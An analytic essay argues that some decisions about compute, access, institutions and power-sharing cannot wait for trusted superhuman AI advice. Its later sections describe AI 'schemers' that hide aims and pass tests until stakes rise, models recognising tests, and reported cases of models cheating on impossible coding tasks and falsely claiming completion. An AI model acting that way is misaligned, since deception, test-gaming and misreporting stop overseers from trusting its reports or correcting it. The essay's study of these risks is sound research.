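# Decisions That Must Be Made Before Superhuman AI Advice Is Available

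## What it means to leave other problems to aligned AI

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their overseers intend. Many people who expect AI to become far more capable than humans hold the deferral view, that every other problem can wait until aligned, superhuman AI exists to solve it. They reason that if researchers solve alignment, humanity can hand problems such as disease, war and the division of new wealth to the aligned systems, and that if researchers fail, those problems will hardly matter. Supporters and critics alike often call this waiting "punting". The timing objection to this view is that some decisions must be made before such AI exists, or before anyone trusts or uses it.

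The view goes back at least to the early 1960s. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) expected that machines with the right motivation could make useful political and economic suggestions, and that they would need to, because their arrival would bring overpopulation and unemployment. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also left part of the question of control to the machines. He thought there should eventually be only one, under the United Nations, and that if America and Russia built the first two, the two machines would presumably decide to join up. Good (1966) gave the argument its best-known form. A machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than humans could, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people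 needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" now means a period in which AI systems do most AI research, so that AI progress becomes much faster. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, which in practice means chips, the buildings that house them and a great deal of electricity. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at practically all mental work.

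Superhuman advice is advice from an AI system that is better than what the best human experts would give on the same question. A system might give superhuman advice about protein structure but not about a treaty. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not guarantee superhuman advice either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adopts a definition of AGI as performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system that outperforms 90% of diplomats may still give worse advice than the top diplomat a foreign minister would consult.

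### The case for waiting

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the deferral view, but they state it fairly before they answer it. In steps, it runs like this:

1. If superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it takes over, and whatever people did about other problems makes no difference.
2. If superintelligence is aligned, people can use it to solve the other problems.
3. So, either way, nobody needs to prepare now for anything but alignment.

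Step 1 is hard to dispute, given what "takes over" means. The argument depends mainly on step 2, which does not specify a time. People can use aligned AI to solve a problem only if the problem is still open when the AI arrives. The argument therefore also needs the premise that, until then, nobody makes a choice about the problem that the AI's users cannot undo.

That premise is true for many problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon speed it up dramatically, a chemist who searches for candidate drugs by hand today makes a difference only to the years before the AI arrives, because its output will then far exceed hers. The opportunity also remains in the meantime, since a molecule that nobody finds this year will still be there to find next year.

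The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a general rule from cases like this in the last chapter of his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group summary of that chapter, he treats a discovery as making information available earlier than it otherwise would be. Getting an answer earlier is worth a lot for questions about AI safety, but little for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, which better-equipped people or machines will probably answer later.

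*Which questions can't we punt?*, a 2026 post on research priorities in AI strategy, takes the rule further. It argues that once AI greatly multiplies humanity's capacity for strategic thinking, a researcher's contribution today may turn out to be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it has benefits before that point or brings that point forward. The post defines an early period that ends a month or two after this capacity reaches a hundred times its present level, and offers an "eyeballed guess" that the period will last five years, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 15. Anything that can wait until then generally should. The post includes much of the work on aligning superintelligent systems in this category, since alignment isn't automatically exempt if priority depends on when an answer is needed.

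Michael Dickens, one of the critics, takes these other problems seriously in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025), but he also concedes that an aligned superintelligence might handle them better than humans would, even if nobody had directed it to work on them.

Waiting can do harm even when a problem can still be solved later. One commenter makes this point in an online discussion, *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* (EA, or effective altruism, is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.) Even if AI were certain to eradicate all diseases in five years, the commenter writes, a lot of children would die of malaria in the meantime. That is a sound reason to give to malaria charities, but it doesn't challenge the premise that AI could still solve the problem once it arrives, since it could still end malaria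 in year five. The timing objection is about choices that leave the AI's users with fewer options when it arrives.

### A century in a decade

How many such choices come up, and how quickly, depends on the pace of change. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that once AI can stand in for human researchers, the world will probably see a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They use "technological" to include scientific and other intellectual advances.

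The calculation uses growth rates from early 2025, when running a model of a given ability was becoming about 10 times more efficient each year and the compute available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying these rates gives growth of at least 25-fold a year in AI research effort, measured in equivalent human researchers. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. A 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400%, which is how the paper gets its figure of 600 times faster. Total research effort grows slowly while AI does only a small share of it, but once AI effort matches human effort, most of the growth comes from AI.

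Progress grows more slowly than research effort because discoveries get harder as a field advances and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Economists call the first effect "fishing out" and the second "stepping on toes". MacAskill and Moorhouse put both into a simple growth model and find that making a century's worth of progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise about 600-fold over that decade, or roughly double every year. In their conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing and AI does not set off a self-sustaining loop of software improvement, effort still rises about fivefold a year, or roughly ten-million-fold in a decade. In the model, that produces more than three hundred years of progress.

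They acknowledge that research needs more than thinking. Drug trials on people take time, and laboratories need equipment. They answer that progress can be very uneven, with mathematics, computer science and computational biology advancing much faster than particle physics and drug development, and that abundant thinking would go into choosing better experiments. To be cautious, they raise the required increase in AI effort to 10,000-fold. Their low projection is well above that, although the paper gives it as ten-million-fold in one place and ten-billion-fold in another. They call the result "more likely than not".

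That seems about as strong as the argument allows. The calculation takes a model of a world in which research effort grows by a few percent a year and applies it to one in which effort quintuples annually. If the model fails under those conditions, a wide margin inside it doesn't help. The calculation also starts only when AI research effort matches human effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely within two decades.

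To convey what such a decade would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, between 1925 and 1935. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis comes in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that the administration would have taken a quite different and far riskier course if it had had to decide within twenty-four hours.

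If everything had sped up equally, including human thought, history would have run the same way, only faster. The difficulty is that human thought does not speed up with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology advances at its actual historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Some institutional procedures also take a fixed amount of time. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the American drug regulator's key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine, which took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Faster progress therefore leaves people less time to deliberate on each decision. This does not make fast progress worse than slow progress, and MacAskill and Moorhouse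 do not claim that it does.

### Four kinds of early decision

Some of those decisions concern compute. Governments and companies are choosing where to build data centres. MacAskill and Moorhouse would like data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain to be spread across several democratic countries, so that power is not concentrated in one place.

Other decisions concern who gets access to the strongest systems. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it, or it can keep the model for its own leadership and a few influential people in one country. If access is restricted in this way, the public faces the intelligence explosion without the advice insiders have.

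Institutions are a third matter, and space law is a useful example because it sounds remote. Someone will have to decide who may own asteroid material. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought major new space agreements were likely by around 2027, and they noted that the last significant one has lasted nearly sixty years effectively unchanged.

The United States and China could also agree to share power, each promising that if it reaches superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that either country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them, so both have reason to sign while neither knows which will get there first. Once one country has succeeded, it no longer has that reason to sign, however good its advisers are.

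### Competence, trust and use

In 1962, Good wrote that the machines would serve as an effective *deus ex machina*, provided that their suggestions were sensible and came in impressive "status-acquiring boxes". He had seen that sound advice achieves nothing until somebody takes it. Whoever takes the advice should also have some reason to believe it.

An AI system's competence varies by task. A system that writes excellent software may be poor at strategic judgement, which is the ability to choose well in large, uncertain, contested situations where feedback is slow or absent. We therefore can't determine when AI can advise on a power-sharing treaty by asking only how capable it is overall.

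To have grounds for trusting an AI system's advice, people need evidence, beyond the system's own assurances, that it is competent on the question and is not slanting its answer. Alignment alone does not provide that evidence. A minister may be unable to distinguish a system that pursues what its overseers intend from one that does not, and a careful minister will then treat the two alike. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an AI system could build a record on forecasts and mathematics, where people can check the answers, and that trust might carry over to matters that are harder to check. Perhaps it will, but a good record in mathematics is weak evidence that a system's advice on a treaty is sound. People could also place a good deal of trust in a system that does not deserve it, such as the sycophantic advisers MacAskill and Moorhouse warn about, which tend to confirm what the user already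 believes.

Decision-makers must also use the AI's advice, and this requirement, though the most basic, may take the longest to meet. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Procurement rules and worries about data privacy explain part of the delay, but habit explains more. Officials could get better advice today by listening to impartial experts, yet to a significant extent they choose advisers for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity. Better software alone is unlikely to change this. *Which questions can't we punt?* likewise cautions against assuming that everyone will be quick to defer to AI on strategy.

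AI can become competent, trusted and widely used at times that are years apart. The latest of these dates is the one that matters for any given decision, and it may differ between government offices.

### The timing objection and what would refute it

The objection to leaving other problems to aligned AI is that some decisions with lasting consequences must be made before the people making them are using an AI adviser that is competent on the subject and that they have good reason to trust. A bad choice at that stage can rule out options that later, better advice would have recommended, so people should prepare for those decisions now, with the judgement they already have.

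The deferral view holds that every problem except alignment can be left to aligned AI, so one clear case of a decision that must be made before superhuman AI advice is available would refute it as stated. Its supporters could weaken the claim to "nearly every problem", but there would then be much less disagreement than there first appears to be with MacAskill and Moorhouse, who themselves see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that shapes human preferences.

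The objection already grants that aligned AI will one day be able to solve all these problems, so showing this would not refute it. The order of events could refute it, because the advice would come in time if AI systems gave superhuman strategic advice, and leaders had reason to trust it and used it, before AI had forced any weighty choice about compute, access, institutions or power. Nobody knows that order at present, and *Which questions can't we punt?* acknowledges that either an awful lot or not that much might happen before AI can do strategic research. The objection could also fail if governments and companies could easily undo their early choices, since a poor decision this year would then matter only until better advice came along. If preparation by human experts turned out not to improve such decisions, the first sentence of the objection would still hold, but the second would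 lose its point.

The case for leaving a problem to AI is weaker if AI might not solve it in time, even if that is unlikely. A reply to *Which questions can't we punt?* considers someone choosing a research topic that matters only late in the transition. AI might fail to do the work in time because the intelligence explosion happens inside a company that neglects it, because the kind of thinking it requires improves more slowly, or because people need the answer sooner than they expected. Suppose the chance of such a failure is 50%, and human work done today keeps its full value if AI fails but under 1% of it if AI succeeds. The expected value of the work is then about half its full value. Even at 90% confidence that AI will succeed, about a tenth remains. According to the reply, topics often differ in importance by more than a factor of two, so halving the value of one will not always change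 which topic a researcher should pick.

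## Which decisions cannot wait for better advice

Every decision has a deadline, the last date on which the option at stake is still open. A decision is "forced" if its deadline comes before AI advice on the question has become competent, trusted and used.

In a hypothetical case, a government has until June 2029 to decide who may buy chips from a factory it has paid for. From January 2028, AI systems give better advice on the question than any economist. An outside body finishes testing them in early 2029, but the government's procurement office doesn't clear them for use until 2030. The government must decide without this advice, even though it existed for almost a year and a half before the deadline. Waiting wouldn't help, because after June 2029 either the default or someone else's choice would stand.

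With that test, the timing objection becomes a short argument:

1. Some decisions are forced.
2. Some forced decisions leave later, better-advised people with fewer or worse options.
3. People who prepare now can make those decisions better than they otherwise would.
4. So some problems other than alignment need work now.

Step 1 is trivial by itself, since someone has to set next year's budget regardless of what AI can do. Most of the dispute is about step 2. Step 3 is an empirical claim about preparation, and arguments about timing can't establish it.

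Someone can accept all four steps and still want AI to make most decisions eventually. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems is very important once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. The timing objection applies to the period before they meet those conditions.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, lists several circumstances in which waiting for aligned superintelligence fails. The paper does not use the four dates, but each circumstance supports step 2 in a different way.

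### Problems that arrive before the advice

Some problems come too early for AI to help solve them. For example, AI might disrupt a society's ability to reason together before anyone can use AI to govern that disruption competently. In the more serious example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, a group that already has some power, perhaps with exclusive access to the strongest models, could use moderately capable AI to take complete control of a country or an AI company. They expect this danger to come sooner than a takeover by AI itself, because a takeover is surely easier when AI systems are helping willing humans who already have considerable power. A human takeover may therefore need less capable AI, though it also needs people who are willing to try.

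A later superintelligence could probably undo many mistakes. If a government adopts a clumsy tax or funds the wrong line of research, better advice will help it change course. A seizure of power is different because the people who carried it out would control the superintelligence. An aligned system would do as they intend, so success at alignment would make their position more secure. A superintelligence that served everyone, and that no small group could redirect, could still undo the damage. But somebody would have to choose to build that system rather than an obedient one before it existed to advise them.

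Defenders of the deferral view can also argue that work on other problems won't matter if alignment fails. If so, the value of that work falls in proportion to the chance of failure. Someone who puts that chance at 50% should halve the value, and someone who puts it at 95% should divide it by twenty. The value would be zero only for someone certain of failure, who would have little reason to work on alignment either.

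Early decisions can also change the chance of failure, which the fallback treats as fixed. A developer in a close race may skip an existing alignment method because using it takes time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country with a comfortable lead could take stabilising measures during the fastest period of change, and that compulsory testing before release could slow that period down. They add that such rules would probably need international agreement, since otherwise the rules might only help the countries that ignored them. The success of alignment may therefore depend on these choices about power and institutions.

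Some deadlines can also be moved. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend this for space settlement, where countries could agree that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, or without wide approval. The restriction need not take effect immediately. One trigger MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest is the space economy reaching 1% of the size of the Earth's. *How to make the future better*, an essay on the same theme, mentions temporary norms and "if… then" agreements.

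I think an agreement to postpone is the best reply to the timing objection, if it is meant as advice. It fails as a refutation, because countries would have to make the agreement before the first launch, with whatever judgement they had. But agreeing to wait takes only moderate wisdom, while choosing a rule for dividing up the stars takes great wisdom. Countries could therefore replace the harder decision with the easier one, provided that everyone able to break the agreement joins it.

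### Precedents, and how far they can be reversed

Early decisions can shape problems that only arise later. Governments are now setting norms and laws on autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think these could affect how large drone armies later become. Rules about who may mine asteroids could likewise set a precedent for much larger claims, including claims outside the Solar System.

Many early choices are reversible; countries can rewrite a norm, for example. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction, so the word "irreversible" does not settle much. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, more usefully treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the effects of a choice would fade if people left them alone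 and how far people could undo them if they tried. By that measure, a voluntary guideline on drones is easy to reverse, but a mining right is much harder to reverse once companies have borrowed money against it.

This can happen without anyone intending it, as it does in some polluted lakes. In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) describe what follows when a town stops discharging nutrients into a lake full of algae. The lake does not simply reverse its decline, because nutrients already in the algae and sediment keep recycling. Trout may take many years to return, or may never do so, because a less desirable fish has replaced them. Fisher and Hanemann treat true irreversibility as the extreme case of slow recovery, in which the delay is infinite.

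Early rules about property also create beneficiaries who will defend them. And a delay in reversing a bad rule does more harm when everything else is moving quickly. If a century of technological progress fits into a decade, a rule that takes five years to repeal will govern what would ordinarily have been fifty years of development. So the sceptic is right that many decisions are not urgent, but needs to show for each one how long the reversal would take and who would resist it.

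### Work that takes years

Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would necessarily speed this up much. If a treaty must be in force by January 2033 and takes four years to negotiate, governments have to start by January 2029. AI advice that becomes available in 2031 would come two years too late to help them decide whether to start.

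The adviser could still help with the text, though. Negotiators who began in 2029 could redraft it in 2031 using the adviser's suggestions. The delay means that the decision to begin, and perhaps the choice of who takes part, must come before the advice, but some clauses can wait. AI might also shorten the bargaining. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves imagine AI delegates that exchange their countries' secrets, agree on a deal and forget everything else. Legislatures would still have to ratify the deal.

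People are slow to change too. If humans remain in charge after superintelligence arrives, their decisions will depend partly on what they already know and believe, and they may not be able to learn the background once events move fast.

Decisions about who holds office have the strictest deadlines. In November 2028, American voters will choose a president whose term runs until January 2033. Chief executives often stay for several years, and replacing one can take months or longer. The people in these posts when superintelligence arrives will decide whether to use it for wide benefit, for themselves or for some harmful ideology. Advice that arrives after they take office will be too late to affect the choice of who fills these posts. These choices clearly cannot wait and have lasting effects, but it is less clear what additional preparation they call for, since voters and company boards already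 had good reasons to prefer responsible leaders.

### Deals that depend on not knowing who will win

The United States and China would have to agree to the proposed power-sharing bargain before they learn too much.

The guaranteed 20% of resources that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe is the same expected amount as a 20% chance of getting everything, so a country that valued every additional unit equally would not care which it got. The preference for the guarantee assumes diminishing returns, meaning that the first units matter more than the last.

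Square-root utility represents this simply, by valuing a share *s* of the world's resources at √*s*, so that owning everything is worth 1 and owning nothing is worth 0. For the weaker country, a guaranteed 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of winning everything is worth 0.20. The stronger country also gains, since a guaranteed 80% is worth √0.8, or about 0.89, while an 80% chance of winning everything is worth 0.80. Once it has won, it has no reason to sign, because it would be giving up 1 for 0.89.

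Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research group that also published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, adds that such a deal loses value even before anyone has won. In its example the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side's utility is the logarithm of what it controls, so every tenfold increase counts the same. At even odds, each side would accept any guarantee above 100 units in place of the gamble. That leaves 9,800 units, the surplus, for them to divide as they like. As one side pulls ahead it demands more, and the surplus shrinks:

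| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Surplus, as a share of all resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| 95% | 63.1% | 36.9% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 8.8% |

Forethought shows that waiting in the hope that the odds move back towards even lowers the surplus on average. Suppose the leader's chance is 90% today and will be either 85% or 95% next year, with equal probability. The surplus will then be about 7,480 units or about 3,690, which averages roughly 5,590. Signing today preserves 6,016. Waiting lowers the average from any starting point, because the surplus falls faster as the odds move away from even than it rises as they move back. If the leader is tempted to hold out for better terms, the weaker side can offer it a larger share now, taken from the surplus that delay would destroy.

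This calculation assumes that both sides agree on the odds, but rivals often don't. If each country thought it had an 80% chance of winning, each would demand about 16% of the resources under Forethought's logarithmic utility, and a deal would still be easy. Under square-root utility, each would demand 64%, and no deal would be possible. So whether overconfident rivals can reach a deal depends on how overconfident they are and how sharply returns diminish, which nobody has measured for a great power.

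Enforcement is a bigger problem. A country that becomes able to take everything has a strong reason to break its promise, and sanctions will not deter it. Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, install AI systems that enforce the terms even against their own builders, or jointly build an enforcer. Forethought is unsure that any of these remedies would work but is "more hopeful than not". The AI remedies also have a timing problem, because the countries would need to sign while such systems were new and largely untested.

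Signing early also means not knowing what one is giving away. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought discusses limits to reduce this danger, such as a rule that nobody may stake more than 10% of an eventual claim on future resources. A deal could also allow for a review after a set period, which was thirty years in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. But a review lets whichever party has become stronger demand new terms, which undoes some of what signing early secured.

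The same window for agreement exists within a country, even without a formal bargain. Almost every American might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this agreement to weaken as it becomes clearer who stands to gain.

### When waiting pays

This seems to conflict with a well-known result in economics that favours delay. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) studied choices such as whether to clear a forest whose value is still unknown. The owner cannot undo the clearing, but can wait to learn more before deciding.

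OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical example of the forest decision. If the forest's value turns out to be high, an owner who waited keeps it and gets 320 instead of the 140 from clearing it then. If the value turns out to be low, the owner clears it and gets 140 instead of 60. Committing in advance to keeping or clearing the forest would give up one of these better outcomes. Economists call the expected gain from keeping the choice open until the information arrives "quasi-option value."

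In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that the irreversibility effect holds widely, even when a decision-maker can choose any amount of investment and benefits are not linear. They think the genuine exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. By their account, Arrow, Fisher and Henry had already established the effect for all-or-nothing choices and for linear benefits, even when waiting has a cost, but later economists doubted that it held widely beyond those cases.

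Under this rule, the prospect of excellent information from AI is a reason to keep options open until it comes. That can support deferral, but sometimes keeping options open requires acting early. Fisher and Hanemann reversed the earlier problem by studying pollution, where the irreversible mistake may be a failure to act. A town that waits too long to build a treatment plant cannot bring its lake back, whereas one that builds the plant and later learns that the lake was never in danger can go back to polluting. They used the term "critical period" for the time after which inaction does permanent damage. The OECD makes a related point about climate change, where governments may be unable to recover the money they spend on control or reverse the warming that builds up while they wait. It also notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

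In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a government must choose between two options, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing, with no idea which is which. Choosing now is worth 50 on average. Waiting for an AI adviser that picks the better option 90% of the time, and following its advice, is worth 90 on average.

Now add a rival that may act first and impose an outcome worth only 20 to the government. If the probability of this is *r*, waiting is worth

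90 × (1 − *r*) + 20 × *r* = 90 − 70*r*.

This exceeds 50 as long as *r* is below 4/7, or about 57%. The government should therefore wait even if it thinks the rival is slightly more likely than not to move first. With an adviser that is right only 60% of the time, waiting is worth 60 − 40*r*, which exceeds 50 only if *r* is below 25%. A mediocre adviser justifies much less delay than an excellent one, and a government has to allow for not knowing which it will get, or when.

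Preparation strengthens the case for acting now. Suppose a year of study by human experts raises the government's own chance of choosing well from 50% to 65%. Acting now is then worth 65, and waiting for the better adviser is the better choice only if the risk is below about 36%.

That study can become nearly worthless if the decision is reversible. Suppose the government chooses now and can switch later, at a loss of 20 points, if the 90% adviser tells it to. This plan is worth 80 points without the study, because the adviser catches most mistakes, and 82.4 with it. The study's benefit has fallen from 15 points to 2.4, as defenders of the deferral view would predict for any choice that people can correct with little loss.

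The government could also try to hold the rival back. If an agreement cut the risk from 50% to 20%, the value of waiting for the 90% adviser would rise from 55 to 76. This gain is larger than the gain from the study in either case, and the government could get it without knowing which of the two options was better.

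## Whether AI systems can be relied on to build and vet AI advisers

A government that waits for an adviser who is right 90% of the time also needs a way to tell when it has one. This is easy if an AI system forecasts next month's grain prices, because anyone can compare the forecasts with the actual prices. Recommending how to share power with China is a hard-to-check task, meaning that people cannot reliably grade the output when they receive it. They may still be unable to grade it ten years later, because nobody can observe what a rejected treaty would have done.

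One remedy is to let AI systems vet AI advisers. They would probably do much of the vetting anyway during an intelligence explosion, because human testers would be too slow. But those systems would need vetting too.

1. The government should rely on A's answers to hard-to-check questions only if it has evidence that A answers such questions well.
2. Officials cannot grade the answers, so their evidence comes from a test that another AI system, B, wrote and marked.
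3. B's marks are evidence only if B can tell good answers from bad ones.
4. Whether B can do this is itself hard to check, so the officials turn to another system, C, and then need evidence about C.
5. The chain therefore goes on for ever, returns to a system already in it, or stops at a system that nobody has vetted.

If A, B and C are copies of one model, the chain returns to its start almost at once. But Step 5 leaves out the possibility that the chain stops at something people can check for themselves.

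### Checking a gauge against itself

Philosophers have studied the same problem in human knowledge. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), William Alston asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. If somebody believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, Alston can check by looking, but then he is relying on perception again. Cameras and other instruments don't remove the problem, because someone has to read them. Suppose he finds that 97% of a large sample of perceptual beliefs are true and argues from this that perception is reliable. His argument is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, because its conclusion is not among its premises. But he can claim to know the premises only if he already trusts perception. Alston called this epistemic circularity, and he called a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to draw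 on that same source.

Jonathan Vogel's example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, is closer to the case of an AI adviser. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows, without knowing whether the gauge is reliable. Whenever it reads "full", she notes the reading and also notes that the tank is full. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel calls this bootstrapping. The gauge is in fact reliable, so all her notes are true, but she seems to have learned nothing about its reliability, because a gauge stuck at "full" would have produced the same perfect record. An AI system that grades its own test produces a record like Roxanne's.

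Alston thought that an argument of this kind could still justify a belief if the source was in fact reliable. He conceded that this offered "a stone instead of bread", because the same is true of crystal balls. Battaly likewise argues in *How damaging is epistemic circularity?* that people can be justified in trusting perception even though circularity stops them from satisfactorily showing that it is reliable. Showing that an adviser is reliable matters a great deal to governments, because a minister has to defend decisions to people who doubt the adviser, and they will also doubt its assessment of itself. Chinese negotiators, for example, would have little reason to accept one American model's assessment of another.

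The comparison also gives some grounds for hope. A fuel gauge is not a basic source, so Roxanne could check it by lowering a dipstick into the tank. Likewise, people can test an AI adviser independently on some questions, so the regress is a serious problem only for questions they cannot test this way.

### Deceit, honest error and shared error

An AI adviser might deceive the people it advises. AI researchers call a system a schemer if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden aim. Asking a system whether it can be trusted doesn't help, because it will say yes whether or not it is a schemer. The philosopher Thomas Reid made the same point about asking a man whether he is honest. Testing the system helps little more, since a schemer has good reason to answer well until the stakes are high enough to make deception worthwhile.

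An adviser might also mean well and be mistaken. If its trainers rewarded answers that experienced diplomats liked, and those diplomats tend to overrate summits, the adviser will recommend too many summits. A search for hidden aims would miss this error because the adviser has none.

Several AI advisers might share the same mistake. If five AI systems learned from the same data and the same graders, their agreement may be little more evidence than one system's answer, because a vote corrects errors only when the voters make them independently. A government that consults all five may mistake their agreement for five separate opinions.

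### Greenblatt's plan for handing over

At some point people may have to defer to AI systems, letting them make decisions or following their advice without being able to check it independently. Ryan Greenblatt considers how developers could do this in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). In full deference, AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors, handling other dangers and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt thinks rushing this would be hugely risky and buying more time would be much better. If developers cannot get more time, he would have them defer to systems only slightly above the minimum ability required, because more capable systems are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee.

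He mostly assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming. He also sets aside other things that could make tests misleading, such as outsiders tampering with the training data or a system behaving differently because it recognises a test. His plan therefore mainly addresses honest error. On the default path, he thinks somewhat more of the risk comes from systems that are not aligned, wise or competent enough than from schemers. For a careful developer with months to spare, he thinks schemers probably account for most of the remaining risk.

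The systems he asks for need not be superhuman. He suggests that a reasonable target is to match top human experts at safety research, at thinking of important considerations, and at making strategic decisions under great uncertainty with little feedback. They should be aligned well enough that the situation is about as acceptable as if a group of fairly virtuous human researchers were doing the work, and they should accept correction and shutdown. They would also have to stay this way throughout a project in which perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies work for months at fifty times human speed.

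Strategic judgement is one of these requirements. Greenblatt allows that the first systems might lack it, in which case people could keep making the strategic choices until later systems were ready. That seems sensible, but people would then still make the early decisions about compute, access and power, which is the point of the timing objection.

His main hope is that if the first systems are sufficiently aligned, wise and competent, they will build successors that are more so, and those successors will do the same. He calls this the "Basin of Good Deference", by analogy with a basin where water runs towards the bottom wherever it lands. He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but less sure how hard it is to get into. Making the next generation wiser is itself a hard-to-check task, so a system that started outside the basin might sincerely report progress while each generation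 got worse.

Staying in the basin takes extra work, which Greenblatt calls the "deference-goodness tax". He measures it relative to the research needed to make the systems more capable. If a gain in capability takes a month of research and the tax is 100%, keeping the systems fit for deference takes another month's worth. He thinks the tax could be negligible or ten times the capability research, though he expects it to become small eventually. The extra work uses up some of a developer's lead over less careful rivals. The AI systems could lengthen that lead, for example by making agreements with foreign competitors or by sabotaging them.

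Given a good start and a small or moderate lead, such as one month, Greenblatt puts the chance that the systems successfully manage the risks at ">90%?" (the question mark is his). This estimate depends on the good start, so it is not a forecast that deference will go well. If developers had a 50% chance of a good start and could not succeed without one, a figure of 90% would mean an overall chance of 45%. Greenblatt expects that trying to test the systems properly in only a few months, while capabilities were advancing rapidly, would probably be "a huge mess".

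Much of the difficulty lies in grading. He points out that in philosophy or high-level strategy, people cannot get a highly accurate answer to grade against just by spending more effort. A system that learns from their grades may therefore copy their judgement, including its errors. He proposes, among other things, that developers deliberately train systems with weaker graders and shorter tasks, then measure how the systems behave on harder tasks that better graders can still assess. If the quality of supervision made little difference, it would be more plausible that good behaviour would continue on tasks that even the best graders cannot assess reliably.

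### How honest research could still mislead

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, also set scheming aside and reach a gloomier conclusion. They imagine a series of AI agents in which Agent N and human researchers study Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. They argue that everyone involved could work honestly and still become confident that a dangerous system was safe.

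The trouble comes from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an honesty test in an artificial setting reveals about a more capable system in the real world. Scientists have often judged such questions badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the ether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and then Einstein's theory exposed the mistake. In alignment, by contrast, an over-optimistic assessment may not be exposed until a misaligned system is deployed, and by then it could be too late to correct it. Advice about a treaty between great powers has much the same problem.

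Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to think that AI errors will be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that lets the model being tested recognize the test. They also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that people cannot follow. Current failures are often cruder. According to the companies' own 2026 reports, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks. For now, reviewers can catch many of these failures fairly easily.

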